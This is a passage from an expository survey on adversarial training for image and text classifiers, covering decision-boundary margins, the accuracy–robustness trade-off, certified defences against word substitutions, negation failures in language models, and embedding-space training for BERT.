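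Under ordinary training, the average margin jumped after the first pass and then shrank, so the boundary was moving closer to the data even while accuracy on test images was still improving. When Mickisch and colleagues replaced half the images in each batch with PGD examples, the margin stayed much higher. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, it ended up nearly twice as large. Both networks had the same architecture, so the shrinking did not happen because the network was too small to maintain a larger margin. They describe the paper as work in progress, and most of its detailed results come from small networks on simple images.

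### Conflicts between individual points

The average margin can grow even while some points lose margin. In *Exploring and Exploiting Decision Boundary Dynamics for Adversarial Robustness*, Xu, Sun and colleagues (2023) calculated the boundary's speed relative to each image, which is the rate at which that image's margin grows or shrinks as the weights change. They applied a single adversarial update, on one batch of images, to each of two partly trained CIFAR-10 networks, one with no robustness and one that already withstood 42% of attacks.

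Among the correctly classified images with margins below ε, the boundary moved closer to 28.8% in one network and 29.4% in the other. These were images whose own worst points had gone into the update. All the images share the same weights, so a change that helps one can hurt another. (The same thing happens with augmentation, but there nobody has asked for a margin in the first place.)

Xu and colleagues then designed a training method, DyART, that penalises small margins more heavily than large ones. In the network that started with no robustness, it reduced the share of the most vulnerable images that lost margin in an update from 29.2% to 15.3%. In full training runs, accuracy under attack rose only from 53.2% to 54.7%, and accuracy on unaltered images barely changed. Roughly halving the share of vulnerable images that lose margin in a single update therefore seems to be a poor predictor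 of how robust the final network will be.

### Flatter boundaries and their neighbours

Adversarial training flattens the boundary as well as moving it away. Paiton and colleagues measured curvature at boundary points around 50 of their images, along ten directions each. The boundaries of ordinary networks tended to curve away from the image, while those of adversarially trained networks were much flatter. The difference was strongest in the directions an attack would use and weaker in random ones. They found similar results on the larger architecture, though with only ten images.

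How flat a boundary looks depends on the scale. *Heating Up Decision Boundaries* (Georgiev, Franken and Mukherjee, 2021) simulated random walks that start at an image and counted how many hit the boundary within a set time. A long, thin spike of the wrong class takes up little volume but is easy for a random walk to hit, so the count can reveal fine structure that measures of distance miss. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, adversarial defences made boundaries flatter by an older, coarser measure, but small "wiggles and pockets" remained, and the random walks didn't behave as they would near a flat boundary. Flatness near each image is also compatible with the more complicated boundary in Mądry and colleagues' sketch, because the boundary can still bend a great deal between images.

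Paiton and colleagues also recorded which classes lay across the boundary in their 50 directions. With adversarial training, these neighbouring classes generally became more varied. They measured the variety with entropy, which is zero when all the neighbours belong to one class and rises as they spread more evenly across classes. Entropy rose from 1.41 to 1.98 for deer, and it rose for eight of the ten classes in ResNet-50. They interpret this as weaker alignment with semantic similarity. If the boundary were aligned with meaning, one might expect a cat's neighbours to be mostly dogs and other animals.

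This is suggestive, but there were only ten images per class. In WideResNet-70 the entropy rose for just six classes, and for cats it fell from 1.53 to 1.41, whereas in the smaller network it rose from 1.56 to 1.97. The altered pictures also point partly the other way, because the search had to add shapes that looked like wheels to make the adversarially trained network mistake a boat for a car, while the changes that fooled the ordinary network were mostly invisible. So the robust boundary may lie near more unrelated classes but require more recognisable changes to cross.

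### The cost in accuracy

Adversarial training usually makes a classifier less accurate on unaltered inputs. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) measured this drop for 186 robust image classifiers published up to 2024, taken from a public leaderboard that tests them against the same strong attacks. The last column of the table compares each model with an ordinary model of exactly the same architecture, where he found a published figure.

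| Images and size of attack | Robust models | Accuracy, unaltered (%) | Accuracy under attack (%) | Gap to the same architecture (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, cube, 8/255 | 98 | 87.5 | 53.4 | −7.9 (41 models) |
| CIFAR-10, round ball, 0.5 | 20 | 91.8 | 76.4 | −4.0 (9 models) |
| CIFAR-100, cube, 8/255 | 38 | 66.6 | 32.1 | −14.0 (10 models) |
| ImageNet, cube, 4/255 | 30 | 73.1 | 46.7 | −8.5 (30 models) |

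The ordinary models' figures come from other people's published results, often with different training data and settings, so adversarial training may not explain the whole gap. The direction is still very consistent. Among the 184 models Bunzel could compare by including approximate matches, robust models scored higher than their ordinary counterparts in only two cases, by 0.4 points each. The best results are well above the averages, with the most robust CIFAR-10 model reaching 93.6% accuracy on unaltered images and 75.3% under attack.

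More data can improve accuracy on both unaltered and attacked images. Xu and colleagues' method reached 85.6% on unaltered CIFAR-10 images and 54.7% under attack. When they added artificially generated images to the training set, the same architecture reached 93.7% and 63.9%. Adversarial training and extra examples can therefore contribute to robustness together, since adversarial training worked considerably better here when it had more examples to search around.

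It helps to separate two kinds of failure, as Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, do:

robust error = natural error + boundary error.

Natural error is the share of unaltered inputs that the classifier gets wrong. Boundary error is the share that it gets right but that lie close enough to the boundary for an attack to push them across. Robust error is the sum of the two. Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network, for example, was right on 87.3% of unaltered images and on 45.8% under their strongest attack, so its natural error was 12.7%, its boundary error at least 41.5%, and its robust error at least 54.2%. Zhang and colleagues' training method, TRADES, has a separate term for each part, so a developer can choose how to trade one off against the other. In Xu and colleagues' comparison, TRADES was 2.7 points less accurate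 than standard adversarial training on unaltered images and 1.1 points more accurate under attack.

### Margins wider than they need to be

Adversarial training may lower accuracy partly because it pushes the boundary too far. In *Reducing Excessive Margin to Achieve a Better Accuracy vs. Robustness Trade-Off*, Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli concluded that it widens the margin more than necessary along certain directions, and that this hurts accuracy. In the ruler example with ε = 2, the boundary moves past the true edge at 4, so the model misclassifies sentences that belong to the other class.

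Their remedy is to add examples with deliberately wrong labels, which keep the boundary from moving past them, much as the flipped reviews in the previous section limited the margin from the other side. They report notably better accuracy with no loss of robustness. Liang, Qian and colleagues (2022), in *Towards the Desirable Decision Boundary by Moderate-Margin Adversarial Training*, likewise blame large and unnecessary margins along adversarial directions, which make the adversarial examples of one class mix with the natural examples of another.

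*Increasing-Margin Adversarial (IMA) Training to Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks* (2020) describes a method that gradually enlarges each training example's margin. Once the margins had grown too large, accuracy on new data began to fall, but accuracy on the training data could stay the same because those examples were still on the right side of the boundary. A developer who watches only training accuracy would not notice that the boundary had moved too far.

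If excessive margins explain the loss of accuracy, a smaller ε and a more flexible classifier should reduce it. Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026) prove a version of this in *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training*. They compare the boundary of an adversarially robust classifier with that of the Bayes classifier, which makes the fewest possible errors on the given data distribution. They measure the gap with the Hausdorff distance, which is the farthest that any point on either boundary lies from the other boundary. When the robust classifier's boundary can take any shape, this distance is at most proportional to ε or √ε, depending on how regular the Bayes boundary is.

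This directly bounds fit, meaning how closely the boundary follows the true edge, and the bound approaches zero as ε does. The two rates differ a lot in practice, since the square root of ε is 0.1 when ε = 0.01. However, a real network's boundary can't take every shape, and robustness to a very small ε may not be very useful.

### Robust and non-robust features

Sometimes accuracy falls because the classifier has to give up information it was using. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) states informally that, for some data distributions, the accurate classifier uses many features that are each weakly related to the label, and every robust classifier has to ignore them. *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) credits Tsipras and colleagues with showing that accuracy and robustness can conflict in this way.

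In an example with invented numbers, one strong feature is +1 or −1 and matches the label y 90% of the time. There are also 100 weak features, each equal to 0.2y plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1. The sign of a single weak feature is right only 58% of the time, but the sign of their sum is right 98% of the time. An attacker who can shift every feature by up to 0.4 can change the average of each weak feature from 0.2y to −0.2y, and the sign of their sum is then right only 2% of the time. The same shift is too small to change the strong feature's sign. A classifier that has to withstand the attack is therefore more accurate if it relies on the strong feature, even though that feature is right only 90% of the time.

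The linear formula gives the same result. Each unit of weight on a weak feature adds 0.2 to the average score but subtracts 0.4 from the worst-case score, so adversarial training reduces that weight. If the shift were only 0.02, the sum would still be right 96% of the time, and there would be little reason to stop using it. This is consistent with the bound that Morris and colleagues prove.

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that real image datasets contain many non-robust features, which predict the label well but which small changes to the image can reverse. People can't see these features, but training a classifier for accuracy encourages it to use them. On this view, adversarial training makes a classifier robust by changing which features it relies on, and the classifier loses accuracy because it gives up useful but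 fragile ones.

Their main evidence comes from altered training sets. In one, they changed each image slightly so that a network assigned it to a different class, and then used that class as the label. The set looks mislabelled to a person, but networks trained on it did well on ordinary test images, so the invisible changes must have carried information about the new class. In another set, they kept only features that a robust network uses. Ordinary training on this set produced a classifier with some robustness, without any search for adversarial examples.

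Later papers dispute what these features are. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes that many of them are small parts of meaningful patterns, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers, rather than meaningless quirks of the dataset. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions how useful they are, arguing that if they were as useful as ordinary features, a network should be able to learn good general-purpose representations from them alone. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) argues that some adversarial examples don't use predictive features. These are blind spots of one particular set of weights, which the paper calls "adversarial bugs". The altered datasets show that predictive, fragile features exist, but they don't show that these features account for every adversarial example.

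The term "robust" can mislead in discussions of rewording because it has two meanings. Joshi and He call a feature robust if its relation to the label stays the same across datasets, while Ilyas and colleagues call it robust if it still predicts the label after small changes to the input. The phrase "are you a" could easily be robust in Ilyas and colleagues' sense but not in Joshi and He's. If the phrase shifts a sentence's embedding by much more than ε, no search inside the ε-cube can remove it, so adversarial training does not penalize the classifier for relying on it.

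## Training against word substitutions, and its limits on negation and sarcasm

PGD does not directly produce new wordings, because a step along the gradient moves a word's vector to a point that almost never belongs to another word. Rounding to the nearest word is a poor fix, because a short step usually rounds back to the original word and a long one may round to a word with a different meaning. Developers can instead train on the perturbed vectors without converting them to words. The methods in this section search among real words, or compute guarantees for regions built around those words.

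### Choosing words with the gradient

A small network with invented numbers shows what the gradient can still do. Suppose that a classifier of film reviews gives each word two numbers, with "good" at (1.0, 0.5), "nice" at (0.8, 0.9) and "fine" at (0.6, 0.4). It computes

h₁ = max(0, 2x₁ − x₂)

h₂ = max(0, −x₁ + x₂ + 0.2)

g = h₁ − h₂,

and labels the review favourable if g is positive. The scores are 1.5 for "good", 0.4 for "nice" and 0.8 for "fine", so it gets all three right.

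An attacker who wants to lower the score of "good" can estimate the effect of each swap from the gradient at "good":

change in g ≈ ∇g · (E(w′) − E(w)).

The gradient at "good" is (2, −1), which gives an estimated fall of 0.8 for "nice" and 0.7 for "fine". The attacker correctly picks "nice", but the true fall is 1.1. The estimate is too small because the unit h₂ is inactive at "good" and switches on partway to "nice", so the gradient at "good" doesn't include its effect. Words lie much farther apart than the small steps of PGD, so errors like this can easily change which swap looks worst. HotFlip, an attack by Ebrahimi and colleagues, uses gradient estimates of this kind to choose swaps of characters or words.

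The number of combinations is the harder problem. In *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) allowed each word up to eight substitutes. The median IMDb film review then had 10³¹ possible versions, and the review with the most had 10²⁷¹. About 33 words with eight substitutes each are enough to produce 10³¹ versions. To attack such reviews, they used a genetic algorithm from Alzantot and colleagues, which needs no gradient. It keeps a population of 60 altered reviews and changes and recombines them over 40 rounds. Attacking 1,000 reviews took more than three hours, which is far too slow to repeat at every training step.

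### Training on the swaps a search finds

Faster searches make adversarial training possible, but a model that withstands a fast search may still fail on inputs the search missed. Huang, Stanforth and colleagues (2019), in *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation*, measured how often this happens. They trained small convolutional networks, which scan a text in short stretches, to classify sentences from film reviews. The networks had to withstand either up to three typos, each replacing a character with one next to it on the keyboard, or up to three synonym swaps. For adversarial training, they used HotFlip to search for a harmful version of each sentence, and gave the original and altered versions equal weight in training. For augmentation, they chose the altered version at random from those the same limits allowed.

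These limits were small enough to test every allowed version of every test sentence, up to 1.4 million for typos and about 5,000 for synonyms. The table gives the percentage of sentences each network classified correctly with no changes, under HotFlip, and under every allowed change. The last row is for interval bound propagation, which the next part explains.

| Training | Typos: unaltered | Typos: HotFlip | Typos: every change | Synonyms: unaltered | Synonyms: HotFlip | Synonyms: every change |
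|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 79.8 | 36.5 | 10.3 | 84.8 | 71.3 | 69.8 |
| Augmentation | 79.8 | 37.8 | 13.7 | 85.4 | 72.7 | 71.6 |
| Adversarial (HotFlip) | 79.0 | 74.9 | 25.8 | 85.0 | 76.8 | 74.6 |
| Interval bounds | 74.2 | 73.1 | 73.1 | 81.7 | 77.2 | 76.5 |

The network adversarially trained against typos withstood HotFlip on 74.9% of sentences, but in an exhaustive test it withstood every allowed change on only 25.8%. Mądry and colleagues had found a similar weakness in image networks, which had no robustness to PGD after training against a single large gradient step. For synonyms, the gap between the two tests was only about two points, presumably because there are far fewer combinations for HotFlip to miss.

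The comparison also helps explain why robust training works, since every method except ordinary training used the same set of allowed changes. Random copies raised the exhaustive score for typos by 3.4 points, the HotFlip search by 15.5, and interval bounds by 62.8. For synonyms, the gains were 1.8, 4.8 and 6.7 points. Training against the worst case therefore seems to matter most when there are many possible changes. The score measures only whether the label stays correct under small edits, not whether the classifier handles changes of meaning any better.

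### Interval bound propagation

Interval bound propagation (IBP) avoids the search. It computes a lower and an upper limit for each number inside the network, passing these limits from layer to layer. The limits hold for every allowed input.

In the small network above, suppose that "good", "nice" and "fine" may replace one another. Their first numbers range from 0.6 to 1.0 and their second from 0.4 to 0.9, so the smallest box that holds all three is

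x₁ ∈ [0.6, 1.0], x₂ ∈ [0.4, 0.9].

To find the lower limit of a weighted sum, take the lower end of each input with a positive weight and the upper end of each input with a negative weight. The upper limit uses the opposite ends. For the first unit this gives

lower limit of h₁ = 2(0.6) − 0.9 = 0.3

upper limit of h₁ = 2(1.0) − 0.4 = 1.6.

For the second unit, the sum −x₁ + x₂ + 0.2 ranges from −0.4 to 0.5. Replacing negative values with zero changes this range to [0, 0.5]. The score g = h₁ − h₂ is then at least 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2 and at most 1.6 − 0 = 1.6.

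The lower limit is negative, so IBP can't certify the word, even though the network classifies all three words correctly. The network does score −0.2 at the corner of the box at (0.6, 0.9), but no word lies there, which is the embedding gap again. In deeper networks the limits can also become too wide because they combine extreme values that no single input produces together.

Training with IBP adds a penalty for the worst limit. Jia and colleagues minimise

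(1 − κ) · ordinary loss + κ · highest possible loss within the limits,

where κ is between 0 and 1. With the loss ln(1 + e^(−score)), the ordinary loss at "good" is 0.20 and the highest possible loss is 0.80, so κ = 0.5 gives a total of 0.50. Reducing this total encourages changes that raise the lower limit. For example, if training halved the weight on h₂, so that g = h₁ − 0.5h₂, the lower limit would be 0.3 − 0.25 = 0.05, and the network would then have a proof for all three words.

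IBP may fail to certify a robust classifier, but when it certifies one, no combination of the allowed substitutions can change the label. Even for a review with hundreds of replaceable words, IBP needs at most one pass for the lower bounds and one for the upper bounds.

### The certified results of 2019

The two teams handled the allowed region differently. Jia and colleagues drew a box around the vectors of each word's substitutes and let every word change at once. They added a layer that learns to rearrange the word vectors so that each group of substitutes fits closely into a box. Without this layer, they could certify at most 52.2% of reviews. They also enlarged the boxes gradually during training, because starting at full size lowered certified accuracy by about 5 points.

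Huang and colleagues limited the number of swaps. If only three words can change, a box that allows every word to change is far too large, so they joined the vectors of all one-swap versions of a sentence into a single region and scaled it up by the number of swaps allowed. They could certify more sentences with word vectors adjusted to bring synonyms together and move antonyms apart. With one swap allowed, these vectors raised the certified share for an ordinarily trained network by up to 33.2 percentage points.

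On IMDb, Jia and colleagues' best network still classified 75.0% of reviews correctly after the genetic attack. Using IBP, they proved that it was right on every allowed version of 74.2% of reviews, so its true robustness lies between those two figures. The same kind of network got only 7.9% right under attack after ordinary training and 35.2% after augmentation with four random copies per review. Augmentation with up to 64 copies still fell well short. Robust training lowered accuracy on unaltered reviews from 89% to 81%, and each pass through the data took two to four times as long.

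Augmentation came much closer to IBP training on natural language inference, where the attacker could alter only one short sentence. A simple model that sums word vectors scored 40.5% under attack after ordinary training, 68.5% after augmentation and 75.0% after IBP training. Short texts allow fewer combinations of substitutions, so random copies miss fewer of them, which fits the pattern in Huang and colleagues' results.

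Attacks on the IBP-trained network either succeeded with a couple of word swaps or failed. Attacks on the ordinary network often needed many more. One review took 15 swaps, including those that changed "The creature looked very cheesy" to "The creature seemed supremely dorky".

These gains depend on the list of substitutes being right. Jia and colleagues took theirs from a vector space that keeps antonyms apart, and allowed substitutes only for the words of the original review. A simpler defence they considered would give the same vector to all words connected by a chain of substitutions. In their vocabulary of 50,000 words, one such group would have contained 19,122 words, including "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible". Each word in a chain may be close to a synonym of the one before it, but small differences in meaning add up. Jia and colleagues describe robustness to substitutions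 as necessary but not sufficient for a model that understands language.

### Certificates in 2025 and 2026

Certified training has since gained tighter methods, but the networks have mostly stayed small. *S-GBT*, by Bouri, Erradi and Saoud (2026), builds on *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP* (2025), which limits how steeply a network's output can rise or fall. S-GBT also limits how quickly that steepness can change. If M bounds the first derivatives and T the second, changing the input by δ can change an output by at most

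Σ Mⱼ|δⱼ| + ½ Σ Tⱼₖ|δⱼ||δₖ|.

Training adds the entries of M and T to the loss, which makes the decision boundary smoother.

They report up to 90.7% "certified robust accuracy" for a convolutional network on Yahoo! Answers, a topic dataset, 23.4 points above the older method. This figure measures accuracy under an attack program, not the share of texts proven robust, and by their definition it counts only texts that the network already classified correctly. The network was right on 63.3% of unaltered texts, so it would withstand the attack on about 57% of all texts, compared with 49% for the older method. On IMDb, the same conversion puts the older method ahead, 76% to 73%. The older method's lead may be even larger, because their figure for IBP on IMDb closely matches Jia and colleagues' result for all reviews, including those the network got wrong.

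Large language models need a different approach, because IBP's bounds become too loose in deep networks and outsiders often can't see the weights. *CluCERT* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) makes 1,000 randomly altered copies of a text, discards those whose meaning seems to have drifted, and takes the model's most common answer on the rest. Two texts that differ in only a few words share many of their random copies, which limits how much the distribution of answers can shift. The guarantee holds with 95% confidence. With GPT-3.5, the most common answer could withstand changes to an average of 1.58 words in film review sentences and 3.51 in news articles. These figures are for texts that a language model had already shortened by removing the less informative words.

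Wang and colleagues define this certificate's guarantee to cover any replacement of that many words, not just replacement with synonyms. That includes replacing "good" with "bad", which should reverse the label of a film review, so a larger certified radius is not always an improvement for sentiment. Synonym lists avoid the most obvious cases, but the 2025 and 2026 papers on S-GBT and its predecessor both note that certified defences mostly assume the attacker uses the same list as the defender, which is unrealistic.

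### Negation, mixed sentiment and sarcasm

All these methods train a classifier to keep its label when words are substituted, but negating a text often changes the correct label. La Malfa and Kwiatkowska tested whether training for robustness to small changes also improves semantic robustness, which requires good performance on texts altered by a linguistic rule.

The experiments used small networks of about 40,000 weights and three layers, trained on SST-2, a set of film review sentences labelled favourable or unfavourable. They compared four designs. Fully connected networks take in the whole input at once, convolutional networks handle short runs of words, LSTMs process one word at a time while keeping a memory, and self-attention networks compare each word with the others. All four scored about 90% on ordinary test sentences. Each condition used 20 networks of each design to measure the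 effect of chance.

The test sentences came from templates with slots for words such as "boring" or "fantastic". The negation templates include statements that a film is not bad and that it is false that the film is good. The mixed-sentiment templates combine praise and criticism but leave the overall verdict clear, as in a description of a very good film with a bad plot. One sarcastic template is a suggestion to throw the film "into the ocean".

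The augmented networks received further training with examples of the phenomenon from a collection by Barnes and colleagues. An asterisk marks a figure significantly better than the other for the same design and phenomenon.

| Phenomenon | Training | Fully connected | Convolutional | LSTM | Self-attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | Ordinary | 0.403 | 0.403 | 0.477 | 0.479 |
| Negation | Augmented | 0.406 | 0.425 | 0.639* | 0.595* |
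| Mixed sentiment | Ordinary | 0.471 | 0.499 | 0.511 | 0.549 |
| Mixed sentiment | Augmented | 0.491 | 0.527 | 0.636* | 0.562 |
| Sarcasm | Ordinary | 0.514 | 0.468 | 0.558* | 0.524 |
| Sarcasm | Augmented | 0.530 | 0.468 | 0.481 | 0.624* |

Without augmentation, the networks did about as well as guessing or worse. Augmentation improved LSTMs by 16 points on negation, but left them 27 points below the LSTM score on ordinary sentences. Fully connected networks learned almost nothing from the extra examples, so the effect of augmentation depends heavily on whether the network can represent the pattern. On sarcasm, augmentation improved self-attention networks by 10 points but made LSTMs 8 points worse.

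The gains also depended on the amount of augmentation. La Malfa and Kwiatkowska multiplied the added examples to balance them against the much larger original dataset. A factor of 500 brought no improvement, 750 helped some designs, and 1,000 or more made every model less robust. In a separate experiment with 30 networks, they augmented the training data with Barnes and colleagues' examples and tested on unseen negated sentences. Accuracy on negation rose from 0.492 to 0.549, while accuracy on ordinary sentences fell from 0.904 to 0.884. The benefit was much smaller than the LSTMs' result on templates would suggest.

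### IBP training on the same tests

For the comparison with IBP, they used only fully connected and convolutional networks, again with 20 in each condition, and set ε to 0.001 or 0.01. They tested the networks on the templates and on sentences from Barnes and colleagues' collection. Most differences were small or inconsistent. The clearest losses were in the fully connected networks, whose scores fell from 0.471 to below 0.30 on mixed-sentiment templates and from 0.713 to 0.558 or lower on the collection's sarcastic sentences.

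Convolutional networks improved significantly on negation templates, from 0.375 to 0.495 with the smaller ε and 0.472 with the larger, but even the higher score is no better than guessing. A network that classifies "not bad" as negative because of the word "bad" will score below one half on these templates. Anything that weakens its response to individual words could raise its score towards one half without teaching it negation. The gain did not clearly carry over to the collected sentences, where scores varied widely between networks.

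This test of IBP was narrower than a test of Jia and colleagues' method would have been, because its regions were small cubes around word vectors rather than boxes around lists of synonyms. The vectors were spread over a diameter of about 3.17, so a cube with ε = 0.01 probably contained no second word. Boxes around synonyms might have given different scores, but there is little reason to expect them to teach negation. A box around "good" can train a network to treat "nice" in the same way, but it contains no example in which "not" reverses the label.

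La Malfa and Kwiatkowska suggest that robust training may do active harm because it treats all embedding dimensions as equally important and makes the classifier less sensitive to changes along any of them. The embedding would then become less useful for distinguishing meanings, such as different senses of a word. That would explain the losses, but they present it as a hypothesis and did not test it separately.

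### What BERT's result says about pre-training

La Malfa and Kwiatkowska also adapted BERT to SST-2, without training it specifically on the three phenomena. Its accuracy on ordinary sentences was 0.90, the same as the small networks'. But on the templates it scored 0.793 on negation, 0.697 on mixed sentiment and about 0.845 on sarcasm, far higher than any small network in the table.

They suspect that the main cause is pre-training, in which BERT learned from large amounts of unlabelled text before it was adapted to sentiment analysis, and that this matters much more than depth and attention. They say they can't conclude anything definite. To separate the effects of pre-training and depth, they trained classifiers on different numbers of BERT's layers. More layers improved accuracy considerably on ordinary sentences and a little on negation, but had no clear relation to accuracy on mixed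 sentiment or sarcasm. They also trained a very deep LSTM without pre-training, which matched BERT on ordinary sentences but scored only 0.579 on negation.

The evidence that BERT does better is good for negation but weaker for sarcasm and mixed sentiment. On Barnes and colleagues' sentences, BERT scored 0.855 on negation, while ordinary fully connected networks scored 0.630. But BERT was no better on sarcasm, with 0.711 against 0.713, and worse on mixed sentiment, with 0.602 against 0.698. Its large lead on sarcasm therefore appears only on the templates. This may be because most of the collected sarcastic sentences are unfavourable, which would let a network score well by leaning towards that label, but the published scores aren't enough to tell.

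The templates also cover only a few ways of phrasing each idea, and they leave out nested negation, as in "it is false that the movie wasn't good". BERT was fine-tuned only once because of the computation required, so the results don't show how much its scores vary by chance. It also has thousands of times as many weights as the small networks, so a direct test of pre-training would compare it with an identical network that started from random weights.

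### Negation in current models

Models with far more pre-training than BERT still have trouble with negation, at least outside sentiment, which is a reason to doubt that pre-training taught BERT to handle it. *How Language Models Process Negation* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gave six openly available models pairs of unfinished sentences that differed only in a negation, and checked which of two answers each model preferred. The models chose correctly for 92% to 97% of the positive sentences but only 45% to 58% of the negated ones, which is about the level of guessing. A typical error was completing "An animal that cannot fly is a" with "bird".

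Negation shifted the models' scores towards the right answer in at least 95% of pairs. To change the prediction, though, the shift has to cancel the whole of the original score, as with the flipped pairs used for augmentation. It was often too small to do so, which left the negated sentence on the wrong side of the boundary.

Zhou and colleagues traced the problem to attention in the later layers, which favours words that often occur with the topic regardless of the negation. When they stopped those layers from attending to the rest of the sentence, accuracy on negated sentences rose to 64–69%. They traced this shortcut to pre-training, which complicates La Malfa and Kwiatkowska's inference because pre-training seems to supply both the ability to process negation and a shortcut that overrides it.

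Commercial models have the same weakness. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) built more than 105,000 pairs of questions from six existing benchmarks. Each pair contains a question, such as "What is the capital of Spain?", and the same question with "not". Among the questions it had first answered correctly, GPT-5.6 Luna changed its answer after the negation in 48.0% of cases, and Claude Sonnet 5 did so in 60.3%. In the rest, the models repeated the original answer, such as "Madrid".

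The models repeated their original answers more often when they were more confident in them, as one would expect, since a higher original score takes a larger shift to cancel. Some failures may occur because the questions are unusual. Few people ask what is not the capital of Spain, and a model might treat the "not" as a mistake. Yoon and colleagues checked that the questions were grammatical and unambiguous, but that does not make them natural. "Not bad" is a common phrase in reviews, so BERT's good result on sentiment is consistent with these poor results on questions.

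*Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) found that models' accuracy differed greatly between negation with a prefix ("unlikely") and negation with "not" ("not likely"), even though the meaning was the same. The paper also cites Elkins and Chun (2026), who found that openly available models endorsed forbidden actions 77% of the time under a simple negation and 100% of the time under a compound one. These tests measured reasoning and judgement, so they do not show how well current models classify sarcastic or mixed reviews.

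Yoon and colleagues propose a method that is almost the opposite of substitution training. It trains the model to shift its preference when a negation appears, and to shift it more when the model was more confident in the original answer. They report that this reduced failures on negated questions and damaged the model's general abilities less than standard fine-tuning did.

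## Training on perturbed embeddings and hidden layers, from BERT to large language models

Searching among real words is slow, and certificates that cover every substitution have mostly been practical for small networks. Perturbing the words' vectors instead of the words takes less compute. But the model then trains on points that correspond to no text, so it isn't obvious that this should help with text.

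### Perturbing word vectors

A language model splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector for each. Embedding-space adversarial training adds a small vector δᵢ to each of them, so a text of n tokens becomes

E(v₁) + δ₁, E(v₂) + δ₂, …, E(vₙ) + δₙ, with ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ ε for every i.

PGD looks for the perturbations that raise the loss most, and the model trains on the result.

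In the small review classifier from the previous section, "good" is at (1.0, 0.5) with a score of 1.5, and "nice" is at (0.8, 0.9) with a score of 0.4. Within a straight-line distance of ε = 0.2 from "good", the worst point is about (0.82, 0.59), where the score is 1.05. No other word is that close, as the nearest, "fine", is 0.41 away. But training on this point makes the score fall less steeply in a direction that partly leads towards "nice", so it may also protect against replacing "good" with "nice". Reaching "nice" itself requires an ε of about 0.45, and the worst point within that distance scores only about 0.2, half as much as "nice", so the classifier is then trained on a harder case than any of the actual words.

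Developers use two main losses. The first requires the correct label y at both the original and the perturbed point:

ℓ(f(x), y) + ℓ(f(x + δ), y).

The second requires the correct label only at the original point, and the same output at both:

ℓ(f(x), y) + ℓ(f(x), f(x + δ)).

A one-dimensional model shows the difference. If f(x) = θx and ℓ is the squared difference, the last term of the second loss is (θ(x + δ) − θx)² = θ²δ². This term penalizes the slope θ and doesn't depend on the label, so it flattens the model around each example whether or not the model's prediction there is right.

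Replacing x + δ with a rewording x′ gives consistency training on paraphrases, with the penalty ℓ(f(x), f(x′)). This is closer to the goal of treating rewordings alike, because x′ is a real text. But the penalty only rewards agreement, so a model can satisfy it by giving both texts the same wrong answer. And if the paraphrase has lost the original meaning, the penalty trains the model to ignore a difference that matters.

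Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow published the first well-known version of embedding-space training in 2017, for classifiers that learn partly from unlabelled text. FreeLB, from 2020, trains on the perturbed vectors from every step of the search, not just the last. Both aimed mainly to improve accuracy on ordinary text, according to Zhu, Gu and colleagues (2022) in *Improving Robustness of Language Models from a Geometry-aware Perspective*. Goyal, Doddapaneni and colleagues (2022) note in *A Survey of Adversarial Defences and Robustness in NLP* that some defences also keep a model from overfitting. The evidence conflicts on whether embedding-space training protects text classifiers from attacks.

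### Accuracy and robustness in BERT

*Impact of Adversarial Training on Robustness and Generalizability of Language Models* (Altinisik, Sajjad and colleagues, 2022) compared three ways of training BERT on film reviews. Two versions used data augmentation, one with back-translation and the other with SSMBA, which masks words and has a model fill the gaps. Three were trained on harmful word substitutions found during training. The last two were trained on perturbed word vectors, one with each of the losses above. Both used three PGD steps and limited the perturbation's length to 0.003.

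They then ran four attack programs, all of which substitute words. The table gives the attacks' average success rate on two datasets, IMDb (long reviews) and MR (single sentences). The other columns are for the models trained on IMDb. The Yelp column gives their results on a different kind of review, and the last column gives training time in minutes.

| Training | Attack success, MR (%) | Attack success, IMDb (%) | Accuracy, IMDb (%) | Accuracy, Yelp (%) | Time |
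|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 62.0 | 63.8 | 93.5 | 91.2 | 79 |
| Augmentation: SSMBA | 60.3 | 61.0 | 93.5 | 91.2 | 113 |
| Augmentation: back-translation | 56.5 | 41.6 | 93.4 | 91.5 | 211 |
| Substitutions: A2T | 56.1 | 59.5 | 92.6 | 90.0 | 1,601 |
| Substitutions: A2T with a language model | 57.2 | 49.2 | 92.7 | 89.2 | 1,494 |
| Substitutions: BERT-Attack | 56.1 | 52.6 | 92.6 | 90.0 | 1,495 |
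| Vectors: same label | 60.5 | 66.2 | 93.8 | 92.1 | 158 |
| Vectors: same output | 61.5 | 71.4 | 93.2 | 92.1 | 163 |

Perturbing vectors with the same-label loss made BERT slightly more accurate, including on Yelp, whereas adversarial training usually makes image classifiers less accurate. But the attacks succeeded about as often as before on MR and more often on IMDb.

The results differ widely between attacks, which the averages don't show. On IMDb, the same-label version reduced A2T's success rate from 59.5% to 43.0%, but TextFooler's rose from 80.6% to 94.7%. A2T is the only one of the four attacks that uses the gradient of the loss to choose which word to replace. Training on gradient-based perturbations flattens the loss around each example, which may make the gradient less useful to A2T while leaving the classifier easy to fool in other ways.

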